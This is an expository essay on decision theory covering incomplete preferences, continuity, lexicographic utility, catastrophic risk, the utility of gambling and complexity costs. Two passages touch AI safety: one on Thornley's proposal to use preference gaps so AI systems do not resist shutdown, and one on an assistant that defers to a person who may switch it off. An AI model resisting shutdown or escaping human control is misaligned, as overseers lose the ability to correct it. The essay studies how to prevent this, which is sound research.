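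A critic replied with a small theorem of the missing kind. If an agent can always name the price it would pay to move from one situation to another, and no series of trades can drain its money, then its preferences must be free of cycles. But as the critic acknowledged, such an agent already has complete preferences. The two agreed on the mathematics but not on whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left out a premise, as people often do when they describe a theorem in ordinary language. Adam Bales, who examined the argument from exploitation separately, also concludes that it fails.

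John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a more serious difficulty in *Why Not Subagents?* Wentworth had once argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not follow a dominated strategy, but he now thinks he was wrong. In their view, such an agent could commit to more complete preferences and do better as judged by its original ones.

For example, suppose Ines has a teaching post, and a coin toss decides whether a law firm or an orchestra offers her a job. She may decline either offer, since she prefers neither career to teaching. But a plan to decline whichever offer comes scores (6, 6), and a plan to accept it scores (7, 7). Thornley's policy does not help, because neither law nor music is better than teaching. An agent that maximised the average of her two functions would score law and music at 7 and teaching at 6, and would accept either offer.

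Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers a rule that handles this case while leaving the agent's preferences incomplete. At each point the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and follows one that no other available plan beat at an earlier point. Ines starts by ruling out the plan to stay, and so accepts whichever letter comes. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never end up with a plan that was worse than another from the start, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. The proofs cover sophisticated agents, and also naive ones if the chances of events don't depend on what the agents plan to do afterwards. Resolute agents avoid such plans by definition.

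This answers the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences must leave it worse off, but only if the agent remembers its plan, because once the law firm's letter has arrived, the choice between law and teaching gives it no reason to pick law. Anyone who accepts Negative Dominance will also deny that there was a loss to avoid, because on that view the plan to accept was never better than the plan to stay.

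Petersen also considers whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. This matters because Thornley has proposed using gaps in preferences to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down, and the proposal would fail if the gaps closed. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. When an agent meets options it had not foreseen, its past choices can settle some of its later ones. Petersen proves that the number of options the agent can't compare with one another limits how far this can go. A commenter replied that the narrowing still happens under the rule, but at the start, when the agent picks its plan.

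Aumann's theorem implies that, with finitely many outcomes, there is always some expected utility maximiser that never chooses against Ines's preferences. Agents with and without preference gaps can therefore both avoid loss, but only those with gaps need to remember what they turned down. Whether advanced systems will keep gaps then depends on how people train them and what they reward, which no theorem about rational preference settles.

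Another reason for gaps comes from the people AI systems serve. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an assistant that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but must learn them from the person's choices. The assistant can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may switch it off. Deferring is always its best choice if the person is fully rational. If the person makes mistakes, the assistant stays under their control only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty about what they want.

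Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. People usually have to pick one, even if they can't rank them. Ines might choose the answer that favours law on Monday and the one that favours music on Friday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone in her position will look irrational to an assistant that assumes complete preferences. The assistant would then have less reason to defer to her, though she has made no mistake. They conclude that an assistant must be able to represent incomplete preferences.

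Reversals alone don't show that a person's preferences have a gap, because someone who is indifferent may also choose differently on different days. The test with the raise can separate the two cases. If slightly improving one answer makes the person choose it every time, they were probably indifferent before. If they keep switching, the assistant has evidence of a gap.

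## A small gain against a tiny chance of death

Ines violates the continuity axiom because she cannot rank some of her options, but Clara violates it even though she can rank all of hers. Clara would not accept any added chance of death, however small, for an extra £5. She prefers being alive and £5 richer to staying as she is, and prefers staying as she is to death. Continuity therefore requires some gamble between the £5 and death to be exactly as good as staying as she is. No such gamble exists, because any chance of death makes the gamble worse than staying as she is, and with no chance of death she gets the £5 for certain, which is better.

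The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fails here at the step that gave Nora's watch a utility of 0.7. Suppose being £5 richer has utility 1 and death has utility 0. If staying as she is has a utility of 0.999999, Clara should accept any gamble between these two outcomes in which the chance of death is below one in a million. A utility closer to 1 only makes the acceptable risk smaller. If the utility is exactly 1, she should be indifferent to gaining £5, but she would prefer to have it.

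### Utility as an ordered list

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that, without continuity, an agent who satisfies the other axioms still acts as if maximising expected utility, but the utility of an outcome is an ordered list of numbers. Of two lotteries, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value on the first entry. If they tie, the agent compares their expected values on the second entry, and so on. This is called lexicographic expected utility, because dictionaries order words in the same way.

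*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation that sorts the differences in value between outcomes into classes. Roughly, two differences belong to the same class if neither is infinitely larger than the other. The order of the classes determines the order of the entries.

Clara needs two entries. The survival entry is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies, and the money entry is the number of pounds she gains. Suppose she has four options this afternoon.

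| Option | Chance of death | Expected survival entry | Expected money entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay indoors | 400 in a billion | 0.999999600 | £0 |
| Cross the road for £5 | 410 in a billion | 0.999999590 | £5 |
| Cross the same road for a coin toss that pays £20 or nothing | 410 in a billion | 0.999999590 | £10 |
| Cross a slightly busier road for £1 million | 411 in a billion | 0.999999589 | £1,000,000 |

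She stays indoors and ranks the million last. If she had to go out, she would choose the coin toss over the £5, because both carry the same risk and the money entry breaks the tie.

These preferences satisfy independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery multiplies every difference between their entries by the same positive number, so the entry that decided the original comparison also decides the new one. Clara's later choices therefore agree with her plans, and the money pumps that worked on Vera do not work on her. Clara can also compare any two lotteries, unlike Ines, who has two utility functions but gives neither priority.

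### How rarely money counts

Money mattered in the table only because two options had exactly the same chance of death. Real options almost always differ in that chance. Taking the bus instead of walking changes it slightly, and so does going to a different shop. An agent like Clara would therefore make nearly every decision on safety alone, regardless of money. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, point out that scoring survival as simply 1 or 0 does not prevent this, because the expected score can still take any value between 0 and 1.

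The same difficulty affects public policy. The philosopher Paul Bartha and two co-authors have proposed lexicographic utility as a model of the precautionary principle, with avoiding catastrophe as the first entry. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, applies this proposal to the Large Hadron Collider. Before its test run in 2008, a few critics warned that the machine might create a black hole and destroy humanity. They were almost certainly wrong, but nobody could reasonably give such a disaster a probability of exactly zero. The proposed rule would therefore have required abandoning the experiment, whatever its benefits.

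Ignoring very small risks would not fully solve this problem if there were a precise cut-off, because one more dissenting scientist could push the estimated risk just above it, and again no benefit would be large enough to justify taking the risk.

Ignoring small *differences* in risk creates another problem. Suppose Clara disregards any difference of up to 10 in a billion, and can choose among 101 options, each paying £5 more than the one before and carrying a chance of death 10 in a billion higher. She prefers each option to the one before. But the last option's chance of death is 1,000 in a billion higher than the first's, which is too much to disregard, so she prefers the first to the last. Her preferences form a cycle, like Maurice's. Stefánsson argues that making the cut-off vague does not help, because the rule then either permits such cycles or permits neither option in some pairs.

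Bartha and his co-authors defend their model partly on the practical ground that officials often cannot estimate probabilities and utilities well enough to calculate expected utility. Stefánsson accepts that the model may give better results than the alternatives in such cases. This is a reason to use the model as a rule of thumb, but not to think that catastrophe really has absolute priority.

### Crossing the road

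The standard reply to Clara is that people accept small risks of death for small gains all the time. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* gives the example of someone who drops a £5 note before crossing a street and goes back for it. At best they end up very slightly better off, and a car might kill them.

The example shows that most people are unlike Clara, or at least act as if they were, since some who go back for the note may not think about the traffic at all. It doesn't show that she is irrational. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz make a similar point about a risk as small as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Taking such a risk for a small improvement may be quite reasonable, but the axiom is a requirement of rationality only if *refusing* is unreasonable.

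Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it harder to answer an objection about repeated refusals. Suppose Clara gets a million offers of £5, each with an added one-in-ten-billion chance of death. If she refuses them all, she gives up £5 million to avoid a total risk of about one in 10,000. They reply that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing is not.

Clara cannot use this reply, because her rule also requires refusing the whole package. To accept it, she would have to let £5 million count for something on the first entry of her list. But £5 million is a million steps of £5, and the total can add to that entry only if at least one step does. That step would then be worth some risk of death. So unless she gives up another axiom, she must either refuse any fortune to avoid a tiny risk of death or accept that an extra £5 can sometimes be worth risking her life.

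### From small trade-offs to a disaster

The philosopher Larry Temkin made a similar argument in 2001 about a series of yearly incomes that falls from over $1 million to zero, one dollar at a time. At any point in the series, it seems reasonable to risk losing a dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one. It also seems reasonable for a rich person to refuse any risk of losing everything, however small, in exchange for one more dollar. Temkin argued that these judgements conflict if preferences are transitive and equally good prizes are interchangeable within a lottery.

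Temkin's proof assumed that a lottery is worth its expected utility, which already implies continuity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz replaced it with a proof without this assumption. Five incomes, *a* to *e* from highest to lowest, can show how it works. Suppose that *b*, *c* and *d* are each as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the income just above and a 40% chance of the income just below.

1. Income *b* is as good as a 60% chance of *a* and a 40% chance of *c*.
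2. Replacing *c* with its own gamble gives a 60% chance of *a*, 24% of *b* and 16% of *d*.
3. Replacing *d* in the same way gives a 60% chance of *a*, 24% of *b*, 9.6% of *c* and 6.4% of *e*.

By transitivity, *b* is as good as the final gamble, which can bring at most a small improvement but may bring the worst income. A longer series makes the chance of the worst income smaller, but never zero. Someone who accepts all the small trade-offs must therefore accept some risk of disaster for a small gain.

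The replacements rely on a form of independence, which the Allais choices give a reason to doubt. But those choices depend on the large difference in value between a big prize and nothing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that the proof works even if each income is replaced only with a gamble between its immediate neighbours, which here are two dollars apart.

Stefánsson reaches much the same conclusion without independence, by assuming that if the bad prize in a gamble becomes slightly worse, a higher chance of the good prize can make up for it. If a gamble between *a* and *c* is as good as *b*, we can lower the bad prize from *c* to *d* and then to *e*, raising the chance of *a* each time to compensate. So *b* is as good as some gamble between *a* and *e*. It is hard to see how anyone who simply wants a higher income could deny the assumption.

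Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that we should reject at least one of the small trade-offs. Somewhere in the series a satisfactory income becomes an unsatisfactory one, and a person may reasonably refuse to risk crossing that line for a dollar. The line is vague, so no particular trade-off is clearly wrong, just as removing a single grain never clearly stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

This explains why every step looks harmless, but it still implies that somewhere in the series, losing one dollar is so bad that no chance of gaining one, however high, can make up for the risk. That is hard to believe about income. A similar problem arises for death, even though death seems a better candidate for a sharp line. Clara will die eventually whatever she does, so an accident takes time from her. Her possible lifespans form a series like Temkin's, in which each life is a minute shorter than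 the last. If she would always risk losing a minute for a good enough chance of gaining one, then by the same proof she must be willing to risk immediate death for an extra minute.

Stefánsson explores a compromise in which people may risk a catastrophe for a large enough improvement but not for a small one. In an example with ten outcomes, numbered from worst to best, only the first is catastrophic. Someone with the third outcome would give it up for some gamble between the tenth and the first, but someone with the fourth would accept no such gamble because the possible gain is too small. Trade-offs among the other nine outcomes work normally.

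This fits many people's reactions better than Clara's rule does, but it violates independence. If outcomes three and four can be traded normally against the rest, and outcome three can be traded against the catastrophe, independence implies that outcome four can be too.

### What continuity implies about completeness

Clara keeps completeness and gives up continuity, while Ines gives up completeness and might hope to keep continuity. How much of it she can keep depends on the version of the axiom. Uyanik and Khan (2022) stress in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* that economists have no single standard continuity axiom, but two versions are common in work on incomplete preferences.

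- The Archimedean condition: if A is better than B, then A mixed with a small enough chance of any third lottery C is still better than B.
- Mixture continuity: if a series of mixtures of A and C approaches a limit, and every mixture in the series is at least as good as B, then so is the limit. The same holds if B is at least as good as every mixture in the series.

Clara violates both. For her, any chance of death, however small, outweighs the £5. She prefers staying as she is to every gamble that risks death for the £5, but not to their limit as the chance of death shrinks to zero, which is the £5 for certain.

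Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy transitivity and independence, and the agent strictly prefers at least one lottery to another. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, proved that if these preferences satisfy any two of the Archimedean condition, mixture continuity and completeness, they also satisfy the third. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, they can therefore satisfy at most one of the two continuity conditions.

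Teaching scores 6 on both of Ines's utility functions. Suppose the school adds a weekly music class to the job, which raises the second score to 7 and leaves the first at 6. She prefers the improved job. Unemployment scores 0 on both functions. If the improved job comes with even a one-in-a-million chance of unemployment, its first score falls just below 6 and she can no longer rank the two jobs, which violates the Archimedean condition.

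She could restore the condition by preferring one option to another only when both functions give it a strictly higher score. She would then have no preference between the improved job and the original. But the coin toss between law and music scores 7 on both functions, so mixing any chance of it with the improved job raises the first score above 6, and she prefers the mixture to the original job. She keeps this preference however small the chance is, but loses it when the chance is zero, which violates mixture continuity.

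A short argument shows why she cannot have both. The dream job is better than law and better than music, which she cannot rank against each other. Suppose we mix the dream job with a growing chance of law, until the mixture is about to stop being better than both careers. By mixture continuity, it is still at least as good as each at that point. If it were exactly as good as law, law would be at least as good as music, but she cannot rank the two. It cannot be exactly as good as music for the same reason. So it is still better than both, and by the Archimedean condition it remains better if the chance of law rises a little further. The mixture therefore stays better than both even when it consists entirely of law, which is impossible because law cannot be better than itself.

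*Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2017) extends the result to infinitely many outcomes. It also weakens the Archimedean condition so that it applies only when C is worse than B. Together with mixture continuity, the weaker condition still rules out a gap between any two options if some third option is better than both or worse than both. Most real gaps are of this kind. For example, people who cannot choose between two careers can easily imagine a job they would like more than either.

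McCarthy and Mikkola describe their theorem as an impossibility result. Both continuity conditions are ways of stating that no difference in value is infinitely small compared with another. Many people accept that idea without argument, while completeness has had critics from the start. One could take the theorem as a new argument for completeness, or as a reason to reject independence.

Even if Ines joined Vera in rejecting independence, she would still have to give up one of the two continuity conditions to keep the gaps in her preferences. Karni and Safra (2015) proved that betweenness can replace independence in Dubra's theorem, and Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, showed that the two continuity conditions imply completeness without either axiom. Their proof adapts a method that David Schmeidler used in 1971 for choices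 that need not involve chance. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, use such results to criticise the common view that continuity is a harmless technicality.

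## The gambler who pays for the gamble itself

Clara's preferences change abruptly when a chance of death falls to zero. Felix's change abruptly when all uncertainty disappears, because he values having a stake in the draw as well as the prizes. Economists call this a utility of gambling, or a disutility of gambling if the person dislikes it.

Soon after stating their axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether a person might get some utility from the mere act of taking a chance, which averaging the utilities of the outcomes would leave out. They answered that a "specific utility of gambling" cannot be "formulated free of contradiction on this level", meaning the level of their axioms.

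Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. If Felix adds a bonus g to a mixture of two sure things A and B, he values it at p·u(A) + (1−p)·u(B) + g, which contradicts the theorem unless g is zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which such averaging is legitimate. Harsanyi (1987) argues in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* that people have often misinterpreted these utility functions because they overlooked that the theory disregards the pleasure or displeasure of gambling itself.

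Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that the reduction assumption came closest to excluding a utility of gambling. Felix might prefer two spins of a wheel to one spin with the same overall chances, which would violate the assumption. Later in their book, they suggested dropping it to allow for such preferences. But a taste for gambling also causes problems when there is only one spin.

### A fixed bonus for every gamble

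In the simplest model, the value of a lottery L is

V(L) = EU(L) + g if L has more than one possible outcome, and V(L) = u(x) if L gives x for certain.

Suppose Felix's utility equals dollars and g = 0.5. He would pay up to 50 cents to swap a sure $100 for a coin toss between $90 and $110, which seems harmless. But he would also value a ticket with a 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $99 at 100.4, which is its average payout of 99.9 plus g. He therefore violates stochastic dominance, because he prefers the ticket to a sure $100 even though it can never pay more than $100.

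A dislike of gambling leads to the same problem. Greta subtracts 0.5 from the value of every gamble. She values a 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $101 at 100.1 − 0.5 = 99.6, so she keeps a sure $100 and refuses a gamble that can't pay less. Otto, who added 0.1 to any sure thing, also dislikes gambling in this way, since adding an amount to every sure thing ranks the options the same as subtracting that amount from every gamble.

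Felix would still accept losing gambles if the bonus were smaller. Suppose a ticket pays $100, except that with probability p it pays d dollars less. Taking the ticket instead of a certain $100 loses him pd on average, and he takes it whenever pd is less than the bonus g. Even with a bonus of one cent, he would accept a half-percent chance of losing a dollar in return for nothing except the gamble.

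*The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) describes casino roulette players who bet the same stake on odd and even at the same time. They break even on every number except zero, when they lose both stakes. The bet can only lose money, but with a bonus for gambling worth $1, a player would make it for any stake below $18.50 on each side. The obvious defence is that the player enjoys the spin, so breaking even after a spin is better than never having played. That defence removes the violation by redescribing the outcomes, and it treats the taste for uncertainty as a taste for an experience.

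### Fishburn's axioms

The model so far is only a formula. *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling* (Fishburn, 1980) gives axioms for a more general version. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a technical continuity condition. The main changes are to the other axioms.

- Independence holds only among gambles. A sure thing may gain or lose its place when it becomes part of a gamble.
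- Replacing a prize in a gamble with a better one improves the gamble, provided that it is a real gamble both before and after.

Fishburn derived a single utility function u from these axioms. The agent ranks sure things by u and gambles by the expected value of u, but adds a utility-of-gambling term to a gamble's expected utility before comparing it with a sure thing.

Diecidue and colleagues point out that Fishburn assumed gambles keep the same order with or without that term, so they conclude that it can depend only on a gamble's expected utility. Felix may get a larger bonus from gambles with higher expected utility. But if his utility equals dollars, a coin toss between $99 and $101 must give him the same bonus as one between nothing and $200, so the model can't describe a gambler who is thrilled only by large swings.

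However, the bonus must be restricted somehow. If it may depend on both the gamble and the sure thing offered beside it, we can explain any choice by saying that the bonus was too small when a person takes the sure thing and large enough when they take the gamble. Even cyclic preferences would fit. Amos Tversky may have had this in mind in 1967 when he complained that the approach gave no testable predictions.

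### Why the bonus conflicts with dominance

Diecidue and colleagues use two utility functions, u for gambles and v for sure outcomes, in a model that includes Fishburn's as a special case. The agent values a gamble at the expected value of u, and a sure outcome x at v(x). The agent likes gambling at the level of x if v(x) is lower than u(x), and dislikes it if v(x) is higher. Diecidue and colleagues prove that preferences fit this model exactly when they are complete and transitive, satisfy independence among gambles, and meet a continuity condition.

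The model offers a simple explanation of the Allais choices. In one example, a person with $10,000 in the bank values a sure gain of x dollars at v(x) = ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000), and values each prize in a gamble 5% less than the same sum for certain. The 10% gamble then scores 0.59 and the 11% gamble 0.48, while the sure million scores 4.62 and the 99% gamble 4.49. The person therefore makes both Allais choices but still obeys expected utility when no option is certain. The same approach can describe people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets, if gambling lowers the value of moderate prizes for them and raises the value of very large ones.

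But that 5% has absurd consequences. A coin toss between $1.1 million and $1.2 million scores about 4.52, so this person would rather have a sure $1 million.

Diecidue and colleagues prove that every version of the model has this fault. If outcome y is better than outcome x, a gamble that gives y with probability p and x otherwise dominates x, so its value, p·u(y) + (1−p)·u(x), must be higher than v(x). This holds however small p is, and the gamble's value approaches u(x) as p shrinks, so v(x) cannot be greater than u(x). The same argument with an outcome worse than x shows that v(x) cannot be less than u(x). The two functions therefore agree everywhere except perhaps at the best and worst outcomes, where we can make them agree without changing any preference. An agent who respects dominance is then an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

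The result against treating certainty separately also holds without independence among gambles, if the agent evaluates gambles by a rank-dependent rule whose weights increase strictly with the chances and don't jump near 0 or 1.

A person can like or dislike uncertainty without violating dominance if the bonus or penalty for it shrinks as the prizes get closer together. This is true of Vera's rule, with r(p) = p². The value of a gamble is then its average utility minus half the average gap in utility between two independent draws from it. Suppose utility equals dollars. For a coin toss between $100 and nothing, two draws differ by $100 half the time, so the average gap is $50 and the toss is worth 50 − 25 = 25. For a coin toss between $100 and $99, the deduction is only 25 cents, so the value is 99.25, which is between the two prizes.

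If Felix added half the average gap instead of subtracting it, he would value that second toss at 99.75 and would still prefer a sure $100. He would have a real taste for gambling and satisfy both dominance and transitivity. But he would violate independence among gambles and face the same problems in two-stage choices that Vera did. The formula also doesn't reveal his motive. Vera's version fits someone who dislikes a wide spread of results just as well as someone like Bob, who cares only about results but gives more weight to the worse ones.

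### Keeping dominance and giving up transitivity

In *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect* (2002), Bleichrodt and Schmidt doubted that people choose as the fixed bonus implies. Experiments had shown that very few people choose a dominated option when they can see that it is dominated. But models with a fixed bonus predict such choices in the cases where dominance is easiest to see, when every prize in a gamble is at least as good as the sure thing, or none is better.

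In their model, too, the agent has two utility functions, but the choice determines which one applies. If both options are gambles, the agent compares their expected values under u. If at least one is a sure thing, the agent compares both under v. The idea is that a sure option makes people more aware of the other's risk. Because each comparison uses one function for both options, dominance holds whenever u and v rank the outcomes in the same order.

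Transitivity can fail because the model uses different functions for different pairs of options. Suppose Greta now follows this model, with u(x) = x and v(x) = √x. She considers a sure $30, a coin toss between $100 and nothing (the "wide toss"), and a coin toss between $81 and $9 (the "narrow toss").

| Comparison | Function | Values | Greta prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide toss or narrow toss | u | 50 and 45 | Wide toss |
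| Narrow toss or $30 | v | 6 and 5.48 | Narrow toss |
| $30 or wide toss | v | 5.48 and 5 | $30 |

Her preferences form a cycle, so she is as easy for a trader to exploit as Maurice is. Bleichrodt and Schmidt prove that if u and v rank the outcomes in the same order, the only way to avoid such cycles is to maximise expected utility.

A simpler repair has the same effect. Suppose Greta takes the dominant option if there is one, and otherwise compares expected values after subtracting $5 from every gamble. She prefers a sure $100 to a coin toss between $204 and nothing, which she values at $97. She prefers that toss to one between $100 and $101, which she values at $95.50. But this second toss dominates the sure $100, so she prefers it to the sure $100, and her preferences form a cycle.

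Bleichrodt and Schmidt recommend their model as a description of behaviour. In one experiment they cite, cycles were frequent, and their model allows the most common kind. In another, people wanted to correct their cycles once someone pointed them out, which suggests they did not see the cycles as part of a considered taste for certainty.

### An attempt to measure it

*A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling* (Royden, Suppes and Walsh, 1959) was the first systematic attempt to measure the utility of gambling. The subjects were eight sailors from the Moffett Field air base and eight Stanford undergraduates. In each of six sessions, they chose between options with gains or losses of less than 50 cents, and they could lose at most the $2 of credit they started with. A fair die with nonsense syllables on its faces settled the gambles, so that nobody could favour a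 lucky number. At the end of each session, the subjects drew ten of their choices to play for real money.

The model assumes that people maximise the average payment plus a utility of gambling. To measure this utility, the experimenters offered each subject a choice between a throw of the die for x or y cents and a sure z cents, and varied z until the subject was indifferent. The utility of gambling is that value of z minus the average of x and y. For example, someone who is indifferent between a sure 23 cents and a throw for 10 or 30 cents has a utility of gambling of 3 cents for that throw. Using 27 such gambles, the experimenters drew a contour map for each subject, showing how the utility of gambling varied with the average payment and the difference between the two prizes.

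The maps were irregular. A fixed bonus for gambling would have produced the same figure everywhere on a subject's map, and no map was close to that. Only two subjects, both students, had a positive utility of gambling everywhere, and nobody had a negative one everywhere. Six sailors and three students strongly liked moderately spread gambles that lost money on average. Four sailors and two students disliked widely spread gambles that roughly broke even on average. One sailor was indifferent between losing 2 cents for certain and a throw that would win 4 cents or lose $5.

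Royden and colleagues then used the maps to predict choices between pairs of gambles from the other sessions, and compared these predictions with those of the simpler hypothesis that people maximise their average payment. They left out three students who always did that. Where the two predictions disagreed, the gambling model predicted the sailors' choices better (significant at the 0.002 level), and the simpler hypothesis predicted the remaining students' choices better (at the 0.05 level). They suggested that a well-defined utility of gambling varies considerably between cultural groups, though a sample of eight sailors and five students is too small to establish that.

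An ordinary curved utility function for money, taken from an earlier experiment, predicted the sailors' choices better than the gambling model did. So their choices provide no good evidence of a taste for gambling beyond their attitudes to different sums of money.

The method could not have isolated such a taste anyway. The economist Jacob Marschak pointed out to the experimenters that their model also fits anyone who maximises expected utility. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of money. They are indifferent between $25 and a coin toss between $100 and nothing, so their utility of gambling on this measure is −$25, but the curve of their utility function explains all of their caution. To find a taste for gambling itself, an experimenter needs choices that no curve can explain, such as Otto's two choices or the bet on odd and even.

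### Complexity as a cost

Recent work on complexity has produced formulas very close to Felix's and Greta's. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, study agents who value a lottery at

V(L) = EU(L) − c(L),

where c(L) depends only on the list of probabilities that the lottery assigns to its different prizes. It is zero for a sure thing. A coin toss between $1 and $2 has the same c as a coin toss between $10 and $10,000.

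The formula rests mainly on two axioms. The first is a limited form of branch independence, under which changing a prize that two lotteries share does not change which lottery the agent prefers, as long as the shared prize differs from all the others both before and after the change. The second is dominance between lotteries with the same list of probabilities. These two axioms are equivalent to the formula when combined with completeness, transitivity, continuity conditions and a further requirement about adding a common prize.

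The proviso in the first axiom allows the Allais choices. When the prize on tickets 12–100 changes from nothing to 1 million, it matches the prize on tickets 1–11 in one of the options, so that option changes from a gamble to a sure thing. If nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and x, and the agent subtracts 0.1 from the expected utility of every real gamble, the agent makes both Allais choices for any x between 1.1 and 2.1.

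That fixed charge is one special case. In two others, the charge depends on the number of different prizes or is proportional to the lottery's entropy, −Σ p·ln(p). Entropy is zero for a sure thing, about 0.33 for a 90–10 gamble and about 0.69 for a coin toss. It falls smoothly to zero as one prize becomes nearly certain, so the charge grows gradually as uncertainty is introduced. But the charge doesn't shrink as the prizes come closer together. If it equals the entropy, a coin toss between $100 and $101 is worth about 99.81, and the agent prefers a sure $100. Dominance can therefore fail between lotteries with different lists of probabilities, for much the same reason as it did for Greta.

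An experiment by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger is part of the evidence for some such cost. They measured the certain amount that people valued as much as a 40% chance of $30 and a 60% chance of $20. Then they split the 60% into a 30% chance of $19.50 and a 30% chance of $20.50, which left the average payment unchanged. The certain amount fell by 47 cents on average. According to Dong and Mononen, the curvature of people's utility for money explains less than one cent of this drop. Moving the two prizes further apart, up to $3 on either side of $20, had little additional effect.

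Insurance could help distinguish the versions. Suppose a driver may have no accident, one that costs $500 or one that costs $2,000. With a deductible of $600 (the most the driver pays before the insurer covers the rest), the driver's bill could be $0, $500 or $600. With a deductible of $500, it could only be $0 or $500. If people dislike having more possible results, the value to them of having one fewer should be the same however likely the accidents are, but if they dislike entropy, it should depend on those probabilities.

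### A taste or the effort of thinking

A cost of complexity and a dislike of gambling can be mathematically identical. In 1976 J. R. Meginniss added an entropy term to expected utility to represent a utility of gambling, as *On the Utility of Gambling* recounts. *Utility of gambling II* (2008) works out such a theory for gambles with known probabilities. Dong and Mononen use the sign of the entropy term to distinguish a cost of complexity from a liking for the process that settles the lottery.

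The sign can distinguish Felix from Greta, but it can't be used to determine whether Greta dislikes uncertainty or dislikes thinking about it. Dong and Mononen interpret c as a cost of complexity if, whenever one lottery is no better than another, the agent never prefers a mixture of the two to both of them. Someone who finds complicated lotteries tiring would satisfy this condition, but so would someone who finds them easy and hates not knowing what will happen.

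Effort explains the split-prize experiment better than a dislike of uncertainty does. Dividing $20 into $19.50 and $20.50 adds almost no uncertainty that people care about, yet it accounted for most of the fall. If the fall came from a dislike of uncertainty, we would expect it to grow as the prizes moved from 50 cents to $3 away from $20. But a third prize is one more thing to think about, however close it is to the second. When the experimenters merely listed the $20 prize twice, with a 30% chance each time, people gave almost the same answers as before. So a longer list alone did not put them off, though seeing that the two $20 prizes are the same takes hardly any effort.

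Some violations of dominance are also easier to see than others. Dong and Mononen cite evidence from the options market that investors buy simple yes-or-no bets even when cheaper alternatives dominate them. The dominance takes some work to recognise, and investors who saw it would presumably change their minds. A roulette player who bets on both odd and even can see without help that the combined bet can't make a profit. A taste for the game explains this choice better than a mistake does, and advice wouldn't change it.

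Effort is an awkward reason for Greta's choice, however. By the time she has compared a gamble with a sure $100, she has already done the thinking, and taking the $100 won't undo it. The effort can count against the gamble only if she avoids thinking it through at all, or if she would have to keep thinking about it afterwards. A person in the second case, which Diecidue and colleagues describe, has an ordinary reason to prefer certainty, because it lets them settle their plans and stop thinking about small, uncertain profits.

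A trusted adviser could separate the two explanations. Suppose the adviser worked out how every gamble compared with the sure thing on Greta's own utilities, told her the result, and handled all the consequences. If she only wanted to avoid effort, she would stop deducting the extra 50 cents from the value of gambles. If she still refused the ticket that pays $100 or $101, she would be paying to avoid uncertainty itself.

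## Waiting to learn which prize has been won

A sure thing lets people settle their plans, so even someone with no feelings about gambling has a reason to prefer it. The LessWrong post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* bases an objection to independence on this reason. Suppose Hana likes a trip to Ecuador best, then a new laptop, then a trip to Iceland. She can choose between two coin tosses, both two months away. Both give her Ecuador on heads. On tails, one gives her the laptop and the other gives her Iceland. She prefers the laptop to Iceland, so independence requires her to choose the toss with the laptop.

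She chooses the toss between the two trips. She will travel however the coin lands, so she can book days off, apply for a passport and buy a backpack now. She also knows she won't win a laptop, so she can buy a cheaper one. With the other toss, she would have to prepare for a trip that might not happen, or wait and risk travelling unprepared.

The post adds a version with prices. A trip around the world is worth $2,000 to Hana but requires $100 of paperwork, so she gains $1,900. Driving lessons are worth $1,850, so she prefers the trip. Suppose her grandmother will toss a coin to decide whether Hana or her sister gets the present, and Hana has to do the paperwork before the toss. A 50% chance of the trip is worth $2,000/2 − $100 = $900, and a 50% chance of the lessons is worth $925. Halving the chances reverses her preference, as it did for Otto.

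### Six outcomes instead of three

Several commenters replied that "a trip to Ecuador" is too coarse to be an outcome, because it leaves out whether Hana has prepared. One of them listed six outcomes instead of three. The utilities below are example values that fit her preferences.

| | After preparing for a trip | Without preparing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ecuador | 10 | 7 |
| Laptop | 4 | 6 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |

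If she prepares, the toss between the two trips is worth 7.5 and the toss with the laptop is worth 7. If she doesn't, they are worth 4.5 and 6.5. Her best plan is to choose the toss between the two trips and prepare, which maximises expected utility.

Independence holds in each column, because she prefers the toss that includes the prize she prefers, which is Iceland if she has prepared and the laptop if she hasn't. The apparent violation came from comparing a laptop without wasted preparation (6) with a well-prepared trip to Iceland (5), and then putting a different laptop outcome into the toss. The grandmother's coin has the same explanation. If Hana loses, she is $100 poorer in one gamble but not in the other, so the two gambles don't share a third outcome.

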